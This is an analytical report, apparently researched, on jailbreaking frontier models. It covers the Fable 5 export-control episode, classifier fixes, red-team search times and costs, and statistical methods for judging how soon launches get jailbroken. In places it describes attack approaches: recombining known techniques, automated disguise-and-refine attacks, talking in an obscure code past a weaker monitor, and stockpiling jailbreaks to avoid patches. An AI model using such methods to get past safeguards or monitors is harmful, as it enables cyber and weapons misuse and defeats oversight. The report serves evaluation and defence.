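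Officials also objected to how Anthropic behaved. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received only a demand to take the model down. Both accounts could be partly true, since Anthropic evidently left the model up until the written order came.

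The government and Anthropic had entered launch week with different expectations. On 2 June, the White House had issued an executive order on AI security, and several sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear Fable 5 would be the order's first test case. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* points out that Anthropic released the model before the order's review process existed. But a source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that nobody had objected.

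Anthropic objected mainly that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to jailbreaks of this kind, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models from launching. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

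The claim about the whole industry is slightly overstated, because officials said they were concerned only with models at the level of Mythos. But Moussouris expected many models, including foreign and freely downloadable ones, to match Mythos within months. A rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would then expose most American developers to recalls, while attackers could still use other models.

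Most of the independent comment favoured Anthropic. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so, and that defenders were losing a tool they needed. However, Moussouris, who also signed, said the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report. She had read it only because Anthropic chose to show it to her. Schneier on Security treated the restriction on cyberattacks as bypassed but didn't assess how much the bypass would help an attacker.

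Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the government had relied on powers not designed for publicly available AI systems. According to CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the order.

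On the public evidence, the jailbreak was too weak to justify a worldwide recall. The government had a better case for requesting a short pause, because on 12 June it had a day-old warning from a major investor in the company and little time to check it. An order that explained the concern and set a review date would have been easier to defend.

### The new classifier and its costs

Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique 99.9% of the time, but Anthropic said only "over 99%" in its announcement. The company said that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

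Anthropic doesn't report how many attempts the percentage is based on, or how far the testers varied the wording. The figure also covers only one technique, so someone who gives the model a different harmless-sounding reason to look for flaws might still succeed.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic's announcement, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the government had treated as an emergency two weeks earlier. But Anthropic may have left out reservations that the researchers had.

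The classifier makes little difference to the attack that Amazon demonstrated, because blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws. The classifier would matter more for difficult code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

The change caused more false alarms for programmers, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Moussouris had warned in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders, who need to find and repair the same bugs. In July, after the model returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

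Anthropic later lifted part of the restriction. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the model's successor later in the year, says that users may now have the model look for software flaws but not write exploits for them. Partly as a result, the cyber safeguards interrupt people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about 60% less often per session than the earlier safeguards on Fable 5 did. The new version therefore permits much of what Amazon's researchers needed a workaround to get in June, though the exploit demonstration would still be prohibited.

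### How long the fix took

The government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them, but that doesn't show how long the new safeguards took to build, because the period included negotiations and testing by CAISI as well as the work on the classifier. Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan, but on Thursday Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal.

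Anthropic hasn't said when it first saw Amazon's report. If Amazon's researchers tested only the released product, Anthropic can't have seen it before 9 June. It had read a report by the evening of 12 June, because it discussed one in its statement that day. In the original wording, which Willison copied, Anthropic said it had reviewed "the report". It later changed this to a report that it believed was the basis of the order, so it apparently wasn't certain which document the government had.

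The date when Anthropic finished the classifier is also missing. It must have been before 30 June, because CAISI's testing came before then, but it could have been a week or more earlier.

| Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls imposed, 12 June | Controls lifted, 30 June | 18 |
| Latest date Anthropic first saw the report, 12 June | Fable 5 returns with the classifier, 1 July | 19 |
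| Earliest likely date Anthropic first saw the report, 9 June | Fable 5 returns with the classifier, 1 July | 22 |
| Anthropic first sees the report, 9 to 12 June | Classifier finished, before 30 June | Unknown |

Time to patch was therefore between 19 and 22 days, measured to when the patched product reached users. The engineering took less time. For most of this period, nobody outside could use the jailbreak on Fable 5 because the model was offline. The public had access to the vulnerable version for less than four days, from the launch on 9 June to the cut-off on 12 June.

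These numbers are a poor guide to how quickly Anthropic would patch a similar jailbreak in normal circumstances. If the model had been online, Anthropic could have released a classifier as soon as one was ready, without waiting for the government's agreement. But it might also have delayed the fix or never made one, since it considered the finding minor and the fix annoyed customers. Pliny's method has no time to patch because Anthropic denied that there was a jailbreak to fix.

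The first public jailbreak of Fable 5 has two possible dates. Pliny claimed a jailbreak one day after launch, but the claim remains disputed. Amazon's finding became public on 12 June, three days after launch, and Anthropic later accepted it as a minor jailbreak. Three days is the better-supported figure, although it applies only to a jailbreak of the mildest grade.

When it announced Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of the cyber safeguards on that model, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Two outside organisations had tested the new version, and the security company Gray Swan had run automated attacks on it. The statement does not rule out jailbreaks lower on Anthropic's severity scale. Anthropic has also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test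 them independently.

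## How long experts need to find a universal jailbreak

Pliny claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5 a day after its launch, yet Anthropic reports that testers had already spent thousands of hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Both can be true because Anthropic was counting the hours skilled red-teamers worked and looking for a much stronger kind of jailbreak. Measured in those hours, some safeguards became much harder to break. UK AISI's experts needed ten minutes to break one leading system's biology safeguards and over seven hours to break those of another released six months later. But the same experts were still breaking OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards within hours in mid-2026, and Grok and Gemini models still took little effort to jailbreak.

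### What the hours count

How soon a jailbreak is found after launch depends on how much expert work it takes, how many people are looking, and how much time they spend. Suppose a jailbreak takes a hypothetical 40 hours of skilled work to find. Ten people who start at launch and divide the work perfectly will find it in four hours, while one hobbyist who spends an hour on it every evening will need almost six weeks.

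The number of hours depends on the attackers as well as the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's testers look for new attacks as their daily job, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. Experts also start with techniques from earlier models, and the hours don't include the time they spent learning them. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 system card that many of its private red-teamers have built up their knowledge over several launches. A team that keeps improving will need fewer hours for the next model if the safeguards stay the same, so an increase in hours probably understates how much the safeguards have improved.

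The time needed also depends heavily on the testers' access. An ordinary user sees a refusal or a blocked answer and has to guess what caused it. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the testers the exact wording of its policy, the written reasoning of the "safety reasoner" that checks answers, and live feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. They could see which layer had stopped them and change only the part of the prompt that failed. According to Burges Salmon, a law firm, UK AISI had similarly deep access for its tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, including "helpful-only" variants (models without the usual refusals). These variants let testers work on the classifiers separately.

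A real attacker would have to discover most of this by trial and error, and OpenAI might ban the account in the meantime. The hours that testers with inside access needed are therefore best read as the minimum for an equally skilled outsider working alone.

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. UK AISI looks for jailbreaks that work across a range of malicious requests and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. It requires accuracy because an elaborate prompt can get past the safeguards but make the model's answers too poor to be useful. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* required highly detailed answers to all eight of its questions. A tester who stopped at the first forbidden answer would report a much shorter time for the same model.

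### From ten minutes to seven hours

UK AISI published its best-known measurement in December 2025. It had tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Breaking the later one required a new universal jailbreak and took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that the two attacks performed similarly once found.

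A single search can be short because the tester was lucky. As a rough check, if an expert has the same chance of success in every minute of work, two equally strong systems would produce a gap of 40 times or more in the later system's favour only about once in 40 comparisons. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But chance alone would produce a gap of three times or more in one comparison in four, so the true ratio could be well above or below 40.

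The gap may not show six months of progress. The measurement covers only one pair of systems, and UK AISI doesn't name them or say whether the same company made both. If different companies did, much of the gap could come from how seriously each took safeguards. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the time as rising "between model generations", which makes a comparison of two systems sound like a trend across the industry.

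The seven hours also include the time spent inventing an attack, while the ten minutes don't, because that attack was already public. Without it, the first system might have taken hours to break as well. The improvement is still real, because someone who can only copy jailbreaks from the internet could have broken the first system but might have failed on the second. However, if the finder of the new jailbreak had published it, the next attacker might have needed only minutes to break the second system, until the developer patched it.

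The result is also weak evidence of how much an attacker would gain. UK AISI scored how often the systems complied with harmful requests, and it warns that compliance doesn't show whether the information was accurate or whether a novice could use it. UK AISI also chose one of the most heavily defended subjects, so the gap between the two systems might have been much smaller on other requests.

Seven hours is still less than one working day, and far less than the months of specialist work that would give a jailbreak the lowest discoverability score on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

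### Developers, subjects and open weights

UK AISI found large differences between models that were on the market at the same time. In the talk on its testing, Davies said that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours. The passage of time can't explain this tenfold difference, which is a good reason to be careful with the fortyfold figure. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could find worked on some recent systems.

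The UK AI Security Institute attributes these differences mainly to how much effort and money each company puts into its defences, and to which products get the best ones. The same explanation fits the thirtyfold gap between subjects that Davies reported. The developer had concentrated its defences on biology, and a classifier trained to detect help with pathogens won't detect requests about other subjects.

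Some subjects are also easier to defend than others. Few people have a harmless reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous, so a developer can block such requests without annoying many customers, but programmers often have good reasons to ask about software flaws. Even within one subject, UK AISI found gaps where models answered malicious requests without a jailbreak.

UK AISI jailbroke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed models, but in about the same time as closed models with weak defences or on subjects that developers hadn't prioritised. FAR.AI's written summary of Davies's talk describes open-weight models as 15 times easier to compromise, but that figure doesn't appear in the transcript. The time needed to find a jailbreak also matters less for these models, because a person with the weights can cheaply train away the refusals instead of looking for a prompt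 that gets round them.

Models' general capability was only weakly related to their resistance to jailbreaks in a public attack competition that UK AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan. UK AISI compared each model's score on GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with how well the model resisted a selection of the competition's attacks. Differences in GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

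Davies noted that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but the effect was tiny compared with the fortyfold gap. Greater capability can even help the attacker. If a model understands an obscure language or code that the smaller model monitoring it doesn't, the attacker and the model can converse in it without triggering the monitor.

The R² is based on success rates in a contest covering many kinds of request, not on hours spent searching for biology jailbreaks, so it doesn't directly explain UK AISI's search times. GPQA is also a crude measure of capability, as Davies acknowledged. Still, the finding is evidence against the hope that jailbreaks will disappear as models get smarter, so a company that wants its next model to hold out longer will have to spend money on defences.

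### Hours against OpenAI's cyber safeguards

In 2026, OpenAI's system cards began to include how long experts took to find universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, UK AISI developed one for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert red-teaming. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but UK AISI couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem, so there is no second time to show how much the changes helped.

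Six hours is longer than the ten minutes Davies reported for subjects outside biology, but the two times can't establish that safeguards improved, because Davies didn't say which subjects or which model the ten minutes covered. An improvement would make sense, since OpenAI had built up its cyber safeguards over the three previous releases.

UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. According to OpenAI, some worked on extended tasks such as finding software flaws and developing exploits. The jailbreaks also did not appear to reduce the model's hacking ability on public benchmarks, so an attacker would have had close to its full capability.

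Several rounds of testing, unlike a single test, can show how fast experts find another jailbreak after the developer has responded to the last one. UK AISI expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks even after OpenAI's fixes. An outsider without the testers' access might have needed much longer, but the results suggest that the safeguards still had many weak points.

OpenAI also estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. This is compatible with UK AISI's results, because the amount blocked depends mostly on how wide a range of requests the safeguards catch, while a jailbreaker needs only one gap they can exploit repeatedly.

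Computers now do part of the searching. OpenAI used the equivalent of running one Nvidia A100 chip for more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. It then tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak hardly reduced its ability. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks. OpenAI later added protections that stopped the jailbreak.

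There is no sensible way to convert those GPU-hours into expert hours, because an automated search can try thousands of poor ideas that a person would skip and may never reach some that a person would think of. In February 2026, AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate more of the work, a model that takes a person days to jailbreak may no longer be well protected, and the cost of computing will matter more than human hours.

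### Searches that found little or nothing

Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 tested an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers. Participants had to get a guarded Claude model to answer eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 people took part and spent an estimated 3,700 hours in total. The system held for about five days before someone got answers to all eight questions. Four participants eventually did so, but only one had a universal jailbreak.

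The same event can therefore be measured as five days or as 3,700 hours of combined effort. Neither figure is the time a single expert would need. Participants averaged about 11 hours each, many presumably tried the same ideas, and the person who found the universal jailbreak contributed only a small part of the total hours.

Anthropic's researchers later tested a newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for more than 1,700 hours without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. That result alone is weak evidence that the newer system was stronger, because at the challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, 1,700 hours of testing would produce none about 63% of the time. The paper's comparison of several systems is better evidence. Red-teamers found weaknesses in the new system at the lowest rate, and their quickest find took longer than on any other system.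 The new system also flagged 0.05% of real user traffic, against 0.38% for the original classifiers, so its extra robustness didn't come from blocking more traffic.

An unsuccessful search gives only a minimum for the time needed to find a universal jailbreak. If every hour of work had the same independent chance of success, 1,700 hours without success would make it unlikely that the average search takes less than about 570 hours. But red-teamers' hours aren't independent. If fifty people each spend two days trying the same well-known tricks, they learn little after the first few of their combined 800 hours, and someone with a new idea may then succeed in an afternoon.

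The same caution applies to the thousands of hours that testers spent on Claude Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doesn't break the total down by tester or subject, and it expects that someone will eventually find such a jailbreak. The jailbreak that led to the model's suspension in June was much narrower.

The result is more impressive because UK AISI was one of the testers. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and in spring 2026 it broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. If it gave Fable 5 a similar amount of attention, Anthropic's cyber safeguards were considerably harder to break than OpenAI's at the time. But it may have had less time or less access.

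OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met the company's severity criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to preserve the model's ability to do the task and unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block. The testers could see which safeguard had blocked an attempt, so they had more help than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours they spent testing.

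That is a better result than for GPT-5.6, where private testers reported problems that OpenAI had to fix, but the standards differed somewhat. For GPT-5.6, a universal jailbreak first had to produce forbidden output on several examples, and longer tasks were then used to sort the findings. For Astra, OpenAI's severity criteria took into account how much ability the model lost when jailbroken. A jailbreak that worked but left the model much weaker could therefore have counted for GPT-5.6 in July but not for Astra in September.

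OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to Astra's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. The part of the system card on jailbreak testing doesn't list UK AISI among Astra's outside testers. A result from UK AISI would have been the most useful comparison, since the institute had succeeded in every round against GPT-5.6.

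No published figures have turned up for how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak in Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. UK AISI's red team kept publishing on other subjects through November 2026, but none of its post titles mentions a timed jailbreak of these models.

### Fifty-eight dollars for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard measures effort by how much money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak using FAR.AI's toolkit of known techniques (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*).

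About one in sixteen random combinations worked on Grok 4.5, so an attacker would need 16 tries on average, at an estimated cost of $58, or less than $4 a try. No combinations worked on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the average can't be calculated and the $14,000 figure for them is only a minimum.

These costs are easier to compare across models than most expert hours. Every model faced the same attacks under the same conditions, so a difference between two models can't come from variation in a tester's performance. FAR.AI can rerun the toolkit on new models, but it plans to update the attacks as defences change, so later results may not be directly comparable with these.

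The costs are for a low-effort attacker who doesn't learn from failure. Someone who could design combinations as well as FAR.AI's experts would usually need only one or two tries against Grok 4.5. The costs also exclude the work of building the toolkit, although a person could find some of its parts online in about fifteen minutes.

Experts might break GPT-5.6 Sol for much less than the $14,000 figure for FAR.AI's software. UK AISI's experts often needed only hours, and at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, ten hours would cost $2,000. The two results are compatible because UK AISI's experts could invent new attacks, adapt to the model's replies and see inside the safeguards, while FAR.AI's software recombined old techniques. UK AISI also tested pre-launch versions that lacked some of OpenAI's later fixes.

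FAR.AI's result is more relevant to the many people who would try known tricks on whichever model is easiest to jailbreak, likely Grok. UK AISI's result is more relevant to a criminal group or hostile state that can afford specialists, although these attackers would lack UK AISI's inside access.

### Which figures can be compared

The most useful comparisons keep the tester, subject and standard of success the same. Few of the published numbers do.

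| Figures | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes and over 7 hours for two systems' biology safeguards | Yes, but it is a single pair, and one attack was already public |
| 30 minutes and 5 hours for different developers' models | Yes, roughly, though the models are unnamed |
| Over 7 hours for biology in 2025 and 6 hours for GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity | No, because the subjects and requests differ |
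| 6 hours for GPT-5.5 and "often within hours" for GPT-5.6 | Only loosely: neither took experts weeks, but one time is vague and the access may have differed |
| 6 hours for GPT-5.5 and thousands of hours for Fable 5 | Only in direction, because the second is a total for many testers who didn't succeed |
| 3,700 hours in Anthropic's challenge and 1,700 for its newer classifiers | Not as evidence of improvement, since the second search could easily have failed by chance |
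| FAR.AI's costs for four models | Yes, for attacks that recombine known techniques |
| FAR.AI's costs and UK AISI's hours | No, because the attackers and methods differ |

The evidence is strongest for differences between developers. UK AISI's hours in 2025 and FAR.AI's costs in 2026 both show large gaps between companies, even though the teams used different methods. The evidence for change over time is weaker because it depends heavily on one pair of unnamed systems in biology, and the two OpenAI results in cybersecurity show no clear increase between April and July 2026.

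The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is probably best placed to produce a consistent series of jailbreak times, since it had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. It would need to test each new model with the same requests, give its testers the same access, and publish the hours taken for each named model. But AISI says its public report isn't meant to compare particular models or developers. It also relies on companies for the inside access that makes its tests so demanding, and a company whose model was jailbroken in ten minutes would have little reason to want that published. Davies called attack time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

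## What the date of a first jailbreak says about robustness

Expert search times are scarce and hard to compare, so people often judge a model's safeguards by how soon someone jailbreaks it after launch. The argument usually runs like this:

1. Someone jailbroke the model within a day of its launch.
2. Nobody could have jailbroken a robust model that fast.
3. Therefore the model's safeguards don't work.

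Schneier on Security's two-sentence post on Claude Fable 5 makes a version of this argument. The premises show at most that the model isn't robust, but the conclusion goes further. Safeguards that a determined person can beat may still stop a lot of misuse.

An early jailbreak is much stronger evidence of weak safeguards if a hobbyist with no inside access finds it on launch day, if it is universal in biology or cybersecurity, where the developer has put its best defences, and if an outsider repeats it on the released product. A hostile state could presumably do at least as well as the hobbyist, and it would need only one technique that works. The answers it got would probably be useful too, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaking a frontier model no longer makes it much less capable.

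### What people unlock on launch day

Few launch-day claims fit that description. The best-documented ones, against GPT-5, involved petrol bombs, and Anthropic disputes Pliny's claim against Fable 5. Davies explained that a model can look very robust in its system card and very weak on Twitter in the same week because developers concentrate on a small set of dangerous requests, while people posting online can choose any request that produces something shocking.

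Comparing jailbreaks by speed alone also groups very different findings together. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, described UK AISI's universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 as "the same pattern" that had forced Fable 5 offline. Both efforts took at most a few days, but the Fable 5 jailbreak was minor by comparison, and UK AISI had inside access.

### Ten people, two hours a day

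Even a serious jailbreak on the first day may be weak evidence of how hard it was to find, because many people are searching at once. Suppose N people search independently, and each finds a jailbreak at a constant rate of λ per hour of work, so one person working alone needs 1/λ hours on average. The chance that one person has found nothing after t hours is e^(−λt), so the chance that all N have found nothing after t hours each is e^(−Nλt), and the expected time to the first success is 1/(Nλ) hours.

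In the table, ten people each search for two hours a day, which adds up to 20 hours of work per calendar day, spread evenly around the clock. The ten-minute and seven-hour figures are close to UK AISI's two measurements for biology safeguards. The 7,000-hour figure is invented to represent a very strong product.

| Average effort for one person | Expected calendar time to first jailbreak | Chance of a jailbreak within a day |
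|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | Almost 100% |
| 7 hours | 8.4 hours, about a third of a day | 94% |
| 7,000 hours | 350 days | 0.3% |

A product that takes seven hours of work to break is 42 times as hard to break as one that takes ten minutes, but people will probably report both as jailbroken on day one. A first-day jailbreak is therefore almost useless for telling them apart. It is strong evidence against the 7,000-hour figure, though, because ten people would be over 300 times as likely to break a seven-hour product on the first day as a 7,000-hour one.

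That evidence disappears if many more people search. With 10,000 people each searching for two hours a day, the expected time to a first jailbreak of the 7,000-hour product drops to 8.4 hours, the same as for the seven-hour product with ten searchers. The premise that nobody could break a robust model in a day is true only if few people try, and a flagship launch from OpenAI or Anthropic attracts far more than ten people.

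### Shared tricks and old techniques

The time to the first jailbreak mostly reflects what the best few people can do, because searchers differ in skill. The calculation adds up the rates at which they find jailbreaks, so one expert who needs two hours on average contributes five times as much to the total as a hundred novices combined, if each novice needs 1,000 hours on average.

Searchers aren't independent either. Timm and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated what a jailbreak costs, because ten successful jailbreaks may be minor variations on one idea. They measured how many building blocks each pair of jailbreaks shared and gave near-duplicates less weight. Searchers who copy the same guides should also get less weight. If ten people's ideas overlap so much that they amount to three independent searches, the expected time to jailbreak the seven-hour product rises from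 8.4 hours to 28, which falls on the second day. Sharing ideas can also speed up a search, as when Albert built on another jailbreaker's idea to break GPT-4 in about a day.

Old techniques change the result more. The calculation assumes that attackers start with nothing at launch, but Hall points out that they can try every published technique on a new model. An attacker with 100 old techniques, each with an independent 3% chance of working on the new model, has a 95% chance that at least one will work. A developer could therefore block 97% of the old techniques and still see someone jailbreak its model within minutes. The 11 catalogued techniques that worked on Fable 5 on its first day required no new research.

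The constant success rate is also unrealistic. A revised version of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* describes an attack in which a model writes several disguised versions of a harmful request, drops the unpromising ones and refines the rest for up to three steps. Of its 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step and few at the third. The steps don't measure time, and each success unlocked only one request. But if human searches follow the same pattern, people find the easy jailbreaks quickly and the success rate then falls, so a model that isn't jailbroken in its first few days may last much longer than the table suggests.

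The study also found that two types of automated attack succeeded on 2.7% of attempts against Fable 5 (about one in 37) and 8.2% against its successor, Fable 5.1 (about one in 12). Software could make that many attempts against either model on launch day, so the date of a first jailbreak would be unlikely to reveal the difference. The researchers used a different attacker model for Fable 5.1, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

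### Upper and lower bounds

Tenable's statement that it jailbroke GPT-5 within 24 hours gives an upper bound, since the work could have taken twenty minutes or twenty-three hours. A report that no jailbreak has been found yet gives a lower bound, since the first could come tomorrow or in two years. Statisticians call both kinds of observation censored, because they know only that the event falls before or after a certain time.

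A lower bound on the time to a first jailbreak should count only the time when people could attack the model. On 30 June, three weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for it. But the public had been able to use the model for less than four days of that time, so the statement is better evidence about whether Anthropic's invited testers could find one than about whether the public could.

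Leaving out the models that nobody has broken makes the average time to a first jailbreak too short. For example, if three of five models were jailbroken after one, two and three days, and the other two were still unbroken after 60 days each, the three known times average two days. But the five models were under attack for a total of 126 days, with three first jailbreaks, which gives an average of 42 days if the daily chance of a jailbreak is constant and the same for all five. That assumption is probably false, so 42 days is a rough estimate, though a much better one than two days.

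An automated search can also find no jailbreaks when many exist. Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, a sample of that size would still contain none about 5% of the time, so the test can't rule out a share just under 0.3% with 95% confidence. Their toolkit allows more than 100 million combinations, and 0.3% of those would be over 300,000 jailbreaks, though the real number may well be zero. The $14,000 minimum cost for these models comes from the same kind of calculation.

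*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) measures how many attempts a jailbreak takes instead of how many days. For each harmful task, the team's software tries up to ten attack plans on an AI agent and records which one first succeeds. If all ten fail, the task stays in the data as "no success within the budget". The team then adds up the share of tasks broken after one plan, after two plans and so on up to ten. A higher total means the jailbreaks came earlier.

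Suppose attackers have a budget of three plans. After one, two and three plans, they have broken 50%, 60% and 60% of tasks on Model A, and 10%, 30% and 60% on Model B. Both end at 60%, but the three shares add up to 1.7 for Model A and 1.0 for Model B, because attacks on Model B took longer to succeed. A similar score for launches would require knowing how many people attacked each model and for how long, which is much harder to find out than the date of a post on X.

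### Jailbreaks that people keep back

"None found" is a valid lower bound only if anyone who found a jailbreak would have made it public. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that the strongest attackers may not be using their jailbreaks yet, because use makes a jailbreak easier for the developer to discover and patch, and because a more capable model will be more useful to misuse later.

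The essay turns this into a small model. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, so the chance that it still works after a wait of Δ months is 2^(−Δ/h). Models' capabilities double every τ months, and the essay assumes that each doubling adds one unit to what the jailbreak is worth. The expected value of waiting is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

and it is highest at Δ = h/ln 2 − τ, or at zero if that is negative.

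The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, which is the AI testing group METR's estimate of how long it takes for the length of tasks that models can complete to double. With that value, an attacker gains by waiting only if the jailbreak's half-life is longer than about three months. If the half-life is a year, the attacker should wait 13 months. The jailbreak would then have a 47% chance of still working, but it would be worth four times as much if it did, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value.

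Publicly known jailbreaks may not last long enough. About 30% fewer of 0DIN's catalogued techniques worked on Opus 4.8 than on Opus 4.7, about six weeks earlier, which implies a half-life of about twelve weeks. A secret technique should last longer because the developer can't train against it directly. The essay cites an estimate that secret software flaws have a median life of about five years.

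The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that an attacker must choose between using a jailbreak now and using it later. An attacker who can use it without the developer noticing can do both. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks but gives no example.

Some attackers clearly aren't saving their jailbreaks for later. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks in attacks. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) describes offers of jailbreaks for Claude 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on a Telegram channel. It also reports that on 10 June, the day after Fable 5's launch, a Russian-speaking forum user claimed to have extracted and bypassed the model's system prompt. Criminals have reasons to exaggerate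 what they sell, and ZeroFox sells security services. These cases also can't show that stockpiling is rare, because anyone carefully stockpiling jailbreaks wouldn't advertise them.

Someone who finds a jailbreak and saves it for a later model could distort the public record for both models. The current model would seem to resist jailbreaks for longer than it did. If the person then used the jailbreak on the later model's launch day and someone noticed, that model would seem to have failed within hours, although its predecessor had the same weakness. Judging by the dates, robustness would seem to have fallen when it hadn't changed.

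In July 2026, Pliny chose not to publish a technique said to work on all leading models, so the public knows of the claim but not the method. Keeping the technique from people who would copy it is a good reason not to publish, but without the method, outsiders can't reproduce the jailbreak, grade its severity, or tell when a patch has stopped it.

People who find a jailbreak and want to tell the developer may not have a good way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that searching for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies, and that legal protections for security researchers may not clearly cover such searches. In response, some jailbreakers post on X and others stay silent. The date of a first jailbreak therefore partly reflects how easy the company makes it to report one.

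### Whether one success is enough

Developers also argue that a safeguard can work without being robust. In its June statement, Anthropic said it aimed to keep ordinary jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones very expensive to produce, and use monitoring to detect and shut down attacks that succeeded. By that standard, a minor jailbreak three days after launch is not a failure. But a company that predicts some jailbreaks can claim that almost any jailbreak fits its prediction, unless it says beforehand which ones would count as failures. Anthropic's draft severity scale could help with this.

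Detection matters most when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of catching each harmful request, independently of the others, and the developer bans the account as soon as it catches one. An attacker who needs one answer will escape detection 95% of the time, but one who needs 50 will escape only 8% of the time. This supports the developers' case when it comes to biological weapons, because a novice would probably need help at many stages. Detection is much less reassuring for cyberattacks, because one answer might contain a working exploit for widely used software.

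*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* argues that with millions of interactions a day, even a small success rate produces a steady stream of harmful outputs. That overstates the problem somewhat, because its success rates apply to deliberate attacks and most interactions aren't attacks. But attackers can automate their attempts, so a low success rate per attempt is weak protection unless monitoring stops them early. Davies thinks some safeguards have improved a lot, but expects dedicated attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods in response.

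Making models harder to jailbreak is useful even if every model is eventually jailbroken, because many would-be attackers have little skill, money or patience. The strong version of the critics' argument would still hold if a lone outsider found a universal jailbreak on launch day and others confirmed it, particularly if monitoring missed it. No public launch-day claim meets that standard.

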